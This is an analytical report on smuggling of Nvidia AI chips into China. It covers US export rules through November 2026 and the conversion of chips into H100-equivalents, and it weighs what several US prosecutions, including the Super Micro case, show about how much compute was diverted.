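# Chip smuggling cases as evidence of how much AI computing power China holds

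## The export rules and the units used to count chips

AI chip smuggling to China means moving advanced processors there without the licence that US export controls require. The United States began requiring licences for the most powerful AI chips in October 2022. Since then, and especially since 2025, American prosecutors, officials in several Asian countries and reporters have described such chips reaching Chinese buyers through shell companies and third countries. Outsiders have no inventory of China's data centres, so these accounts have become a main source on how much computing power (compute) the country holds beyond what it buys legally or makes itself.

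One statistical study, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates that the total smuggled through 2025 was equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million (the estimators think there is a 90% probability that the true value is in this range). To interpret a single smuggling case, readers need a common unit for comparing chips of different speeds. They also need to know which export rule was in force on the day of shipment, because the same chip could be legal to ship one month and illegal the next.

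### What AI chips do

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a chip as generally smaller than a postage stamp, with billions of components that store, move and process data. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, which are built to do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. An AI model consists largely of billions of stored numbers. During training, the chips use those numbers to process text or images, and adjust them slightly after each pass. When someone uses the trained model, chips compute an answer from the question and the finished numbers.

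Training and running an AI model both consist of arithmetic, so the number of chips a company has limits how much of either it can do. If a training run needs the work of 1,000 H100s for 100 days, the owner of 10,000 H100s could in principle finish it in ten days, while the owner of 100 would need almost three years. When running a model, a company with fewer chips serves fewer customers or serves them more slowly.

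Computing power only loosely limits how capable Chinese models can be. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, argues that the gap between American and Chinese models is probably narrower than the gap in compute, because Chinese laboratories can train on the outputs of American models (a method called distillation) or steal the models. It adds that offering a copied model to many users still takes chips.

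Training the most advanced models requires large clusters, and ChinaTalk's model of frontier compute counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. If twenty firms each had 100 smuggled chips, those chips would add to China's total, but no firm would have enough of them for a large training run.

### The H100-equivalent

The chips in the smuggling cases come from several Nvidia generations, so a simple count of them is misleading. Analysts convert the count into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100 chips that would have the same total speed in dense 8-bit operations. "8-bit" means that the chip works on numbers eight binary digits long, and "dense" means that it performs every multiplication, including those with zeros.

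Epoch AI's table of cases lists 400 A100s, an older model, as 126 H100 equivalents (H100e). Its figures for mixed shipments imply about 2.5 H100e for each B200.

| Chip | Nvidia generation | H100e per chip | 1,000 chips in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere | about 0.3 | about 315 |
| H100 | Hopper | 1 | 1,000 |
| H200 | Hopper | 1 | 1,000 |
| B200 | Blackwell | about 2.5 | about 2,500 |

Smuggling 1,000 B200s thus delivers as much compute as smuggling 2,500 H100s. The mix of models can therefore change a total as much as the number of chips does, but indictments and news reports often omit the mix and may instead give a sum in dollars or a number of servers. For the largest US case, against people linked to the server maker Super Micro, Epoch AI assumed that half of roughly 80,000 chips were B200s, which gave about 141,000 H100e. If the number of chips stays fixed, each change of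 ten percentage points in the assumed B200 share changes the result by about 12,000 H100e.

The unit also measures only arithmetic speed. An H200 counts the same as an H100 because it does arithmetic at the same speed, even though it has more memory, which helps with large models. The unit leaves out how fast chips can pass data to each other, which large training runs depend on.

### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

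The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but the regulations apply to them because they are made with American technology. According to a guide in the National Law Review (2026), a controlled foreign-made chip stays under US control after it is built into a foreign-made server. An H100 therefore remains subject to US restrictions when it is sold or transferred in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen.

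The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* traces the tightening of semiconductor controls back to 2018, but the chip rules proper began on October 7, 2022, when BIS released an interim final rule. Such a rule takes effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. According to the summary in BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the 2022 rule placed controls on advanced computing chips and on computers that contain them. The rule covered both the A100 and the H100.

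A year later, BIS revised the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023. BIS said the revision was meant to reinforce the limits on China's ability to buy and manufacture advanced chips. According to Epoch AI, the rules' wider scope also increased the incentive to smuggle. The revision barred exporters from sending these chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, wording that became contentious three years later.

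In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licence requirements to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a lack of clarity afterwards about which parts of the older guidance still applied. As a result, until November 2026 a company in Malaysia or Singapore with no Chinese parent could generally import restricted chips without a US licence, so the first leg of a diversion could look entirely lawful on paper.

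Nvidia developed the H20 to comply with the earlier controls, and the chip sold well in China. According to Epoch AI, the Commerce Department also imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, then reversed the restriction in July, after which China itself restricted H20 imports. Shipping an H20 to China without a licence was therefore legal in March 2025 but a violation in May.

In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow sales of the H200, a far stronger chip, to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on January 15, 2026, made the decision law. BIS had previously reviewed applications to send such chips to China with a "presumption of denial", but under the new rule it judged them case by case.

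Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what goes to customers for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. Applicants must also list intended remote users in China and several other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The H200 still needs a licence, so one that arrives without it counts as smuggled, even though identical chips may be in China legally.

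### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and targets both the shipment of chips through third countries and the rental of chips that stay abroad. The text uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", following an executive order.

BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which it judges to "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to this list. BIS decides on licence applications case by case and, according to the National Law Review, weighs how well the destination country runs its own export controls and cooperates on enforcement.

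Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States are exempt from this requirement, provided that the exporter files monthly reports. Each report must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, the product, the quantity and the date. These reports give anyone counting chips a record that did not exist before. Their value depends on the exporter knowing who is behind the buyer, and a pass-through company hides this by buying in its own name for an undeclared customer.

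The rule against the second route requires a supplier to get a licence before sending chips to any foreign data centre that it knows gives companies from China, or from other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs roughly 1,975 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, which is also ChinaTalk's conversion. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750 H100s or H200s.

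VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the same limit at about 330 of Nvidia's "more advanced" chips, which fits the Blackwell generation. That implies about 2.3 H100e per chip, a little under the 2.5 in Epoch AI's table. Nvidia rates versions of the B200 at somewhat different speeds, and the discrepancy is much smaller than the uncertainty about how many chips were smuggled.

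Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work across sites, because BIS adds up "linked data centers" that work as one pool. It also explains that an exporter must treat a data centre's refusal to answer questions about its customers as a sign of prohibited use. Compute used only to recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users is exempt. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. ChinaTalk doubted whether the Commerce Department would enforce any of this, and noted that the rule does not cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

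BIS also denies that the restriction is wholly new. According to Holland & Knight, the agency holds that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese company bought them or remotely used more than half of the compute. BIS has asked companies that read the phrase more narrowly to report themselves.

There are good reasons to doubt that reading. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that supplying computing capacity fell outside the regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale also notes that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to widen its authority, which suggests that it did not already have the authority it needed. The House passed the bill in January 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes an industry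 that grew up in Southeast Asia on the assumption that such rental was lawful.

Epoch AI's April 2026 smuggling total covers only chips that physically entered China. It excludes remote access, which Epoch treated as generally permitted. If courts accept BIS's reading, some rented chips in Malaysia will turn out to have been illegal exports from the start. That would increase the number of violations but not the number of restricted chips in China.

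### What each official act establishes

BIS grants and refuses licences, conducts end-use checks (visits to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be) and can impose civil penalties without a criminal trial. In June 2026 BIS announced that the German company Robert Bosch would pay it $36 million over shipments to Huawei. The Justice Department brings criminal charges. US customs officers can inspect and seize cargo at American ports, but a server shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia doesn't pass through those ports, so only local customs services, acting under their own laws, can inspect or seize it on the way.

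These bodies produce documents that vary widely in how strong they are as evidence. An indictment means that a grand jury, a panel of citizens who normally hear only the prosecution's evidence, found probable cause to believe that the defendants committed a crime. Its chip counts and dollar amounts are often the most detailed public figures, but they are still allegations.

A defendant who pleads guilty admits the conduct behind the charges in the plea, so the numbers in the agreed statement of facts are more reliable than allegations, though the two sides negotiate that statement and it may leave out shipments that prosecutors suspected but dropped. At trial, prosecutors must prove each element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, but the total number of chips is not usually an element, so a jury can convict over a single shipment in a scheme of fifty. Federal law also punishes attempts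 and conspiracies, so a conviction need not mean that any chip arrived in China.

Epoch AI's model also treats some cases as stronger evidence than others. It assumes that at least half the value in the Super Micro indictment reached China. The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, comes mainly from press reporting, so the model allows for the possibility that nothing was diverted.

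The Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled US goods without a licence. According to a December 2024 BIS listing rule, a committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and where appropriate the Treasury, adds names by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. No judge weighs the evidence. An entry records the committee's view that a company poses a risk, and it seldom includes any information about how many chips the company obtained.

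Selling export-controlled chips within China is not illegal under Chinese law, according to Epoch AI. US regulations also require a licence for transfers within the country, but American officials have little power to enforce that requirement there. The domestic trade therefore produces few court records. However, its sellers have less reason to hide, and reporters have been able to approach them, ask for prices and see contracts.

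## What US prosecutions allege and what they have proved

The trade inside China leaves few court records, so most court evidence about smuggled chips comes from the United States, where prosecutors can reach sellers and brokers. In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce Departments said they had charged 17 defendants in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling worth billions of dollars, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The public cases fit that count, with charges against sixteen people and one company, Hao Global, in six matters. The largest concerns servers made by Super Micro.

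The headline values of the other five cases add up to well over $600 million. The firmest figure for chips that reached China is 1,776, which Epoch AI takes from one defendant's guilty plea. Those chips account for much less than the $600 million. Failed orders explain part of the gap, and much of the rest comes from an allegation made in autumn 2026 that no court has yet tested.

| Case and dates of conduct | Route | Chips and headline value | Reported as reaching China | Status |
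|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions (Geng, Yang), Oct 2022 to July 2025 | From California | H100s and other technology, "tens of millions of dollars" | More than 20 shipments alleged, no chip count | Arrests on a complaint in 2025; a sentence in June 2026 probably belongs to this case |
| Janford Realtor (Ho, Raymond, Li, Chen), Sept 2023 to Nov 2025 | From Florida via Malaysia and Thailand | A100s, H100s and H200s; $3.89 million received | 400 A100s alleged | Charges in Nov 2025 |
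| Hao Global (Hsu), Oct 2024 to May 2025 | From the US; one order named a false Thai end user | H100s and H200s, at least $160 million exported or attempted | 1,776 chips, by Epoch AI's count | Guilty pleas on Oct 10, 2025 |
| Gong and Yuan, from Nov 2023 in Yuan's case | Through staff of a Hong Kong logistics company | No separate value | No separate count | Charges announced in Dec 2025 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English, from Oct 2023 | Planned via Thailand | 750 servers for about $170 million, then 500 more | None | Arrests in March 2026 |
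| Earthmade Computer (Lui), 2023 to 2024 | From Los Angeles via Malaysia and Singapore | A100s and H100s, more than $300 million | 27 servers itemised, the rest alleged in dollars | Indictment on Sept 29, 2026 |

### Janford Realtor

The Florida case is the smallest by value and one of the clearest about quantity. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against Hon Ning Ho and Jing Chen of Tampa, Brian Curtis Raymond of Huntsville, Alabama, and Cham Li of San Leandro, California. Prosecutors allege that the four used a front company in Tampa to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, according to MLex's *US charges US, Chinese citizens in AI chip scheme* (2025). The company, Janford Realtor, had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

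According to Fortune (2025), the indictment describes Raymond as chief executive and sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia processors. If his firm supplied the chips, they left Nvidia's sales channel as ordinary American sales, so a count of Nvidia's deliveries to Asia would have missed them.

Prosecutors described four exports. According to a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore, the first two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and law enforcement disrupted the other two. *DOJ Charges Four in Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia AI Chips*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, lists the goods in the disrupted exports as 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s.

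The 400 A100s equal 126 H100e. If each of the ten supercomputers held eight H100s, the usual number in an Nvidia server, the stopped goods came to 130 H100e. In that case, about half the compute that the group allegedly tried to send never arrived, and adding up every chip in the charges would give roughly twice the compute that was delivered.

The $3.89 million from China works out to about $9,700 for each of the 400 delivered A100s, or around $31,000 per H100e, if all of it paid for those chips. The buyers may have paid part of it towards the shipments that agents stopped, in which case the delivered chips cost less.

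### The $160 million headline

Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on October 10, 2025. The investigation, called Operation Gatekeeper, became public two months later. Nicholas Ganjei, the US Attorney in Houston, called the result the first conviction in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT (2025), a public radio station in Texas. The court set Hsu's sentencing for February 18, 2026.

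According to the Justice Department, Hsu and his associates "exported and attempted to export" H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million over about eight months from October 2024. Two later reports of the figure left out the attempted exports. The security news site CyberScoop reported that Hsu's company had sold $160 million in chips to Chinese businesses, and Dennis (2026) wrote in the newsletter article *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* that the scheme "moved" $160 million in chips.

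One order shows why it matters whether a count refers to boards or chips. The Wire China, a news magazine on the Chinese economy, traced the order through the court documents. On January 15, 2025, a company named Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid the same amount to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards, the circuit boards that hold Nvidia's processors inside a server. Each board held eight chips, so the order included 2,400 chips in total, 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s.

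Hsu falsely told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. The two sides split the order into three transactions, and the first 32 boards were to be picked up in February 2025. When Hsu tried to export the chips through Atlanta, BIS agents detained them. The Wire China reports that the order "never made it" and that the detention led Hsu to change his strategy. Nobody in China received those 2,400 chips, although the order is worth about a third of the headline figure.

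In the same order, Hsu was paying $55.6 million for 2,400 chips, or about $23,200 each. At that price, $160 million would buy about 6,900 chips, and the 1,776 chips that Epoch AI counts as delivered would have cost about $41 million. Treating the headline $160 million as the value delivered to China would therefore overstate the number of chips almost fourfold.

Ganjei said that more than $50 million in wire transfers from companies and individuals with ties to China had paid for Hsu's scheme. At Lenovo's price, that would cover about 2,200 chips, which is close to Epoch AI's count and far below 6,900. The transfers can't give a more precise count, because they presumably included Hsu's own margin and deposits on goods that never left, such as the $1.5 million for Lenovo.

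Two other men face charges from the same operation, and neither case has produced a separate chip count. Prosecutors charged Benlin Yuan with conspiracy to violate the export laws and Fanyue "Tom" Gong with conspiracy to smuggle goods. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), Yuan is a Canadian citizen who runs an IT services company in Virginia, and Gong is a Chinese national who owns a technology company in New York.

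The case against Yuan began with a criminal complaint, which carries less weight than an indictment because an agent swears to the facts before a judge and no grand jury has yet considered them. In the Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* against Yuan, the agent swears to the facts "to the best of my knowledge". The complaint dates Yuan's alleged conduct from November 1, 2023, almost a year before the shipments that Hsu admitted.

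According to Arnold & Porter's summary, Gong and Yuan each conspired independently with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company. Ganjei said that some of Hsu's money also came from a Hong Kong logistics company. If it was the same company, a single customer was buying through several American suppliers, and prosecutors in each case could be describing part of one flow of chips. Adding a guess for Gong and Yuan to Hsu's total therefore risks counting some shipments twice.

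An export declaration alone would not have shown investigators or outside observers the chips' model or true destination. Dennis reports that Hsu's goods were shipped as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". EconoTimes reports that Houston prosecutors also allege that a US warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and applied labels for a nonexistent brand, Sandkyan. Investigators learned the number of chips from orders, payments and messages.

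### The orders that delivered nothing

The case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English involves more hardware than Hsu delivered, but none of it reached China. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, the three tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of restricted chips from a Californian hardware company and ship them illegally to China through Thailand. In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million. That deal fell through, as did an order for 500 more servers in April 2024.

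If each server in the two orders had held eight restricted chips, the three men would have obtained 10,000 chips, more than five times Epoch AI's figure for Hsu's deliveries. Tom's Hardware, a computing news site, reported that the orders totaled more than 1,000 servers and described text messages about finding a client to act as a "pass through partner" for the real customers. The messages are evidence of a plan, and prosecutors could charge a conspiracy even though no server had shipped.

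The deal failed because a supplier looked into the buyer. Briefly's *Three more charged with trying to smuggle GPUs to China*, which summarises other outlets' reporting, reports that English said he was acting for a Thai client, and that Nvidia reviewed the order but could not verify who in Thailand would ultimately receive the chips. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* quotes Nvidia's later statement to a trade magazine that the would-be smugglers had "failed to clear our diligence process" despite several efforts.

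It is less clear whether a supplier tipped off the authorities. In the statement to CRN, Nvidia took credit for refusing the sale but did not mention reporting it. After Lui's arrest, the company said its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, but it did not name them. Agents arrested Zheng on March 22, 2026, almost two and a half years after the first order, and the other two men surrendered three days later. A tip followed by a slow investigation could explain the delay, but agents could also have found the messages for some other reason.

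The status of the charges is also easy to overstate. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the government had until June to decide on formal charges, so the case still rested on a complaint then. CRN and Tom's Hardware had both written that the three were indicted in March.

A refused order is some evidence of demand. If the allegations are true, someone in China wanted at least 750 servers in 2023 and had an intermediary ready to ask for them. The refusal kept this supplier's servers out of China, but the same customer could have gone to another broker with more convincing paperwork. The case should still count as zero in a tally of delivered chips, because any other number would be a guess about a purchase that nobody has documented.

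### From dollars to chips

In the two Los Angeles cases, prosecutors have given dollar values but hardly any chip counts. The earlier case is against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, whose company, ALX Solutions, was based in the suburb of El Monte. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* puts the exports at tens of millions of dollars' worth of sensitive chips used in AI. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the pair founded ALX in 2022, shortly after the first chip controls, that the goods included H100s, and that the complaint describes more than 20 shipments.

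This case may have ended in a conviction. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reported that on June 12, 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China. The notice doesn't name the defendant, but it comes from the US Attorney's office that charged Geng and Yang, both Chinese nationals, so the defendant is probably one of them. If so, the conviction would establish that a conspiracy existed, but it adds nothing to what is known about the number of chips.

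The case against Greg Lui is larger and more recent. Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a technology company in the City of Industry, California. A grand jury indicted him on September 29, 2026, and agents arrested him on October 1. According to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), he faces three counts involving more than $300 million worth of servers. He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

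Prosecutors allege that from 2023 to 2024 Lui and others used false documents naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore to buy servers from American manufacturers, then had freight forwarders send the servers to China. The chips included A100s and H100s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). NDTV Profit reports that the alleged conspiracy in the charging papers lasted until at least mid-August, well after the purchases described. The later date does not by itself mean that more chips moved, because a conspiracy can continue after its last shipment.

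The indictment gives both a price and a quantity for one purchase, 27 servers that Lui ordered in January 2024 for about $7.614 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges*. The Los Angeles Times reports that the servers contained H100s, that a packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, and that a co-conspirator soon afterwards emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone to China. If the email is genuine, it is unusually direct evidence, because it covers the leg from Malaysia to China, which American export papers do not record.

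A price of $7.614 million for 27 servers works out to $282,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,064 servers. With eight H100s in each, they would hold roughly 8,500 chips.

The calculation assumes that every server held eight H100 chips, that the January 2024 price held throughout, and that all the servers arrived. It also assumes that prosecutors valued the servers at what Earthmade paid, not what Chinese buyers paid. If the $300 million is the resale value, it includes Earthmade's profit, and the number of chips is smaller.

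Prices from the other cases give an idea of how far the answer can move.

| Order | Goods | Price per chip, at eight per server or board | Chips that $300 million would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng case, October 2023 (failed) | 750 servers for about $170 million | about $28,300 | about 10,600 |
| Lui, January 2024 (allegedly delivered) | 27 H100 servers for about $7.614 million | about $35,300 | about 8,500 |
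| Hsu, January 2025 (first lot detained) | 300 boards for $55.6 million | about $23,200 | about 13,000 |

The prices differ partly because Hsu was ordering boards with processors on them, while Lui bought complete servers, which also have a main processor, memory, networking parts and a case. Lui's price is therefore the better guide for a charge about servers, and the result from Hsu's board price is probably too high. The Zheng price comes from an order that nobody fulfilled.

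If some of the chips were A100s, there would be many more chips but only slightly more compute. Suppose a third of the $300 million was spent on A100s at about $9,700 each, the rough price from the Florida case, and the rest on H100s at Lui's price. That would buy about 16,000 chips, nearly double the 8,500 if all the money went on H100s. The compute would rise only slightly, from 8,500 to about 8,900 H100e, because older chips in these cases seem to be cheaper in about the same proportion as they are slower.

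Earthmade's receipts give a lower figure. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that the company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. At $282,000 per server, that would pay for about 620 servers, or 5,000 chips. The receipts leave out 2023 and any other payers, so they do not contradict the $300 million. But bank records are usually better evidence than a prosecutor's valuation, so a cautious reader could use 5,000 as a working figure instead of the 8,500 implied by the headline. The 27 itemised servers would account for only 216 chips.

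### What the court records can and cannot settle

Dennis added the headline values of four cases to get roughly $974 million in "diverted chips and servers": $510 million from the Super Micro indictment, $300 million from Lui's, $160 million from Hsu's plea and $3.89 million from Florida. Dennis notes that each figure measures something slightly different. Most of the goods in Hsu's case, by value, seem never to have reached China, and the Florida figure is a payment received. Only the $510 million and the $300 million are values of goods that prosecutors say went to China, and neither has been tested at trial.

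Four of the five smaller cases add up to about 10,400 H100e: 1,776 from Hsu's deliveries, 126 from the Florida shipments, about 8,500 from Lui's servers and none from the Zheng orders. The fifth, ALX, would add between 600 and 3,900 if "tens of millions" means $20 million to $90 million and all of it was spent on H100s or H200s. Lui's servers make up about four fifths of the 10,400, so the total would fall to about 1,900 if a jury acquitted him and the verdict matched what happened. Hsu's deliveries are about 0.3 percent of the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled through 2025.

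A ruling in one of the American cases could also affect how much of the alleged total prosecutors can prove. An EconoTimes overview of five prosecutions with 14 defendants reported guilty pleas, judgments and "one decision excluding key evidence", but did not say which case this was or why the judge excluded the evidence. American judges most often exclude evidence because investigators obtained it unlawfully or because it breaks a rule on what a jury may hear. Exclusion for either reason would not mean that the chips were never shipped. If the judge excluded emails or shipping records, prosecutors may have to drop the shipments that depended on them, which would lower the proven quantity without changing the number of chips in China.

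Court papers are most reliable on routes and prices. Malaysia appears as a transit country in the Florida case and in Lui's. Thailand appears in the Florida case and in the plan attributed to Zheng, and Hsu invented a Thai customer for Lenovo. BIS put both countries on its licensing list in November 2026. The prices come from purchase orders and deposits, which a defendant had no reason to falsify for the supplier he was paying. They cluster between $23,000 and $35,000 for an H100 or H200 bought in the United States.

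Prosecutors write "at least $160 million" or "more than $300 million" because they charge what their documents support, so the amounts for delivered chips can safely be treated as minimums. The true amount could be only slightly higher for a company that agents have searched thoroughly, or much higher for one whose records are mostly abroad. Headline figures that also include attempts, as Hsu's does, can't be treated as minimums because the attempts push them too high.

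The evidence is usually weakest on who finally used the chips. Roman Rozhavsky, a senior FBI official, said after Lui's arrest that Lui had allegedly sold the Chinese government hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology. But in Hindustan Times' account of the indictment, the transaction described in most detail involves only "a buyer in China". In Hsu's case the money came from intermediaries, including the logistics company in Hong Kong, and the customer he named to Lenovo did not exist as described.

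Because of this gap, the numbers are limited evidence of China's capacity to train AI models. Lui's 27 servers held 216 chips, about a tenth of the 2,000 that ChinaTalk uses as the lower limit for a frontier cluster. The charges against Lui give the servers' price and part of their route, but the reported details don't show whether one laboratory gathered many such lots in a single data centre or many firms took a few each.

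## The Super Micro case and the staged inspections

The case against three people linked to the Californian server maker Super Micro has a headline value about eight times that of the case against Lui. It accounts for half of the compute in Epoch AI's list of publicly alleged diversions. It is also the American case in which inspectors twice went to look for the servers. Prosecutors say the smugglers had replicas waiting both times, so the case bears on whether anyone can count chips through site visits.

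### The charges and the route

Prosecutors filed the indictment in Manhattan on March 17, 2026, and it became public two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). It brought three conspiracy charges against each of three people: violating the export control law, smuggling goods out of the United States and defrauding the US government. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and ran its business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

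Super Micro is not a defendant, as the company said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Its chief executive, Charles Liang, later said the accused men had deceived the company too.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China and told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", what to order. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

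The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly backed each order with false documents naming Company-1 as the end user. Super Micro's sales records and American export records would both have listed the servers as being in Southeast Asia.

### How much of the $2.5 billion reached China

Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The $510 million covers only servers assembled in the United States, while the $2.5 billion also includes servers assembled elsewhere, so $510 million could be too low even for those few weeks.

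Outside that window, the only public evidence of how many servers went to China is a passage of the indictment that Epoch AI quotes. In it, prosecutors write that Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" the quantities it was buying, and that "most" of the servers went to China through brokers. They give no total.

A buyer that cannot house or run its servers must have sent them somewhere, but that does not show where. Prosecutors may have better evidence of the destination. They say that the defendants, Company-1's executives and the brokers used encrypted messages to discuss how many servers to order and where in China to ship them. If those messages cover the whole period, prosecutors could add up the deliveries at trial. Until they do, the public case that most of the servers went to China depends heavily on the buyer's lack of capacity.

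Epoch AI estimates that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China, assuming that at least half of the value arrived because prosecutors wrote that most of the servers were diverted. The lower limit is slightly less secure than it looks, because most of the servers could account for less than half of the value if the diverted ones were mainly older and cheaper. However, Epoch AI reads the indictment as showing diversion of B200s, the newer and faster chip, from April 2025, which is evidence that the diverted servers were not mainly older ones.

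Epoch AI's figure of roughly 80,000 chips for $2.5 billion implies about $31,000 per chip, which is within the range of prices in the smaller cases. Applying the same price and mix of models to each dollar figure gives the following amounts.

| Basis | Value | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers that prosecutors date and value (April to May 2025) | $510 million | about 16,000 | about 29,000 |
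| Half of the purchases, Epoch AI's lower limit | $1.25 billion | about 40,000 | about 70,000 |
| All of the purchases | $2.5 billion | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |

The first row gives the smallest amount of compute that the charges support, which is still nearly three times as much as in the four smaller cases whose chips can be counted. The last row gives nearly five times as much as the first, and no public document narrows that range.

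One official statement appears to give a much smaller number than any of these. In the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, James Barnacle of the FBI's New York office refers to "hundreds of servers", but in the Manhattan prosecutors' version he refers to "significant quantities". With eight chips in each server, $510 million would buy about 2,000 servers at Epoch AI's price. Each server would have had to cost more than $500,000 for the total to be in the hundreds, so "hundreds" was probably loose wording.

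### The reported buyer

Prosecutors have not named Company-1. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, identified it in May 2026 as OBON Corp of Bangkok, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. Bloomberg's sources also said some of the servers went to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, one of several end customers.

Both identifications come from anonymous sources. The indictment names neither company, and US authorities had not publicly accused either one when the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal summarised Bloomberg's report in *泰AI國家隊涉入 美超微伺服器內含Nvidia晶片走私中 阿里巴巴為客戶之一*. Alibaba told Reuters that it had no business ties with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers, and that its data centres had never used banned Nvidia chips. In the statement World Journal published, Alibaba's spokesperson denied any part in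 smuggling but did not directly answer a question about past or present use of banned chips in China.

Bloomberg's sources put no quantity on Alibaba's part, so their account doesn't show whether one buyer received enough chips for a large training cluster.

OBON was little known outside the Thai technology business. World Journal cites a May 2024 press release in which OBON described plans to install Nvidia servers in a small Bangkok data centre as part of its work on Siam AI. Siam AI is a Thai cloud company that later became an official Nvidia partner. Its chief executive, who used to run OBON, said Siam AI had no part in any smuggling and imported chips only for its own use.

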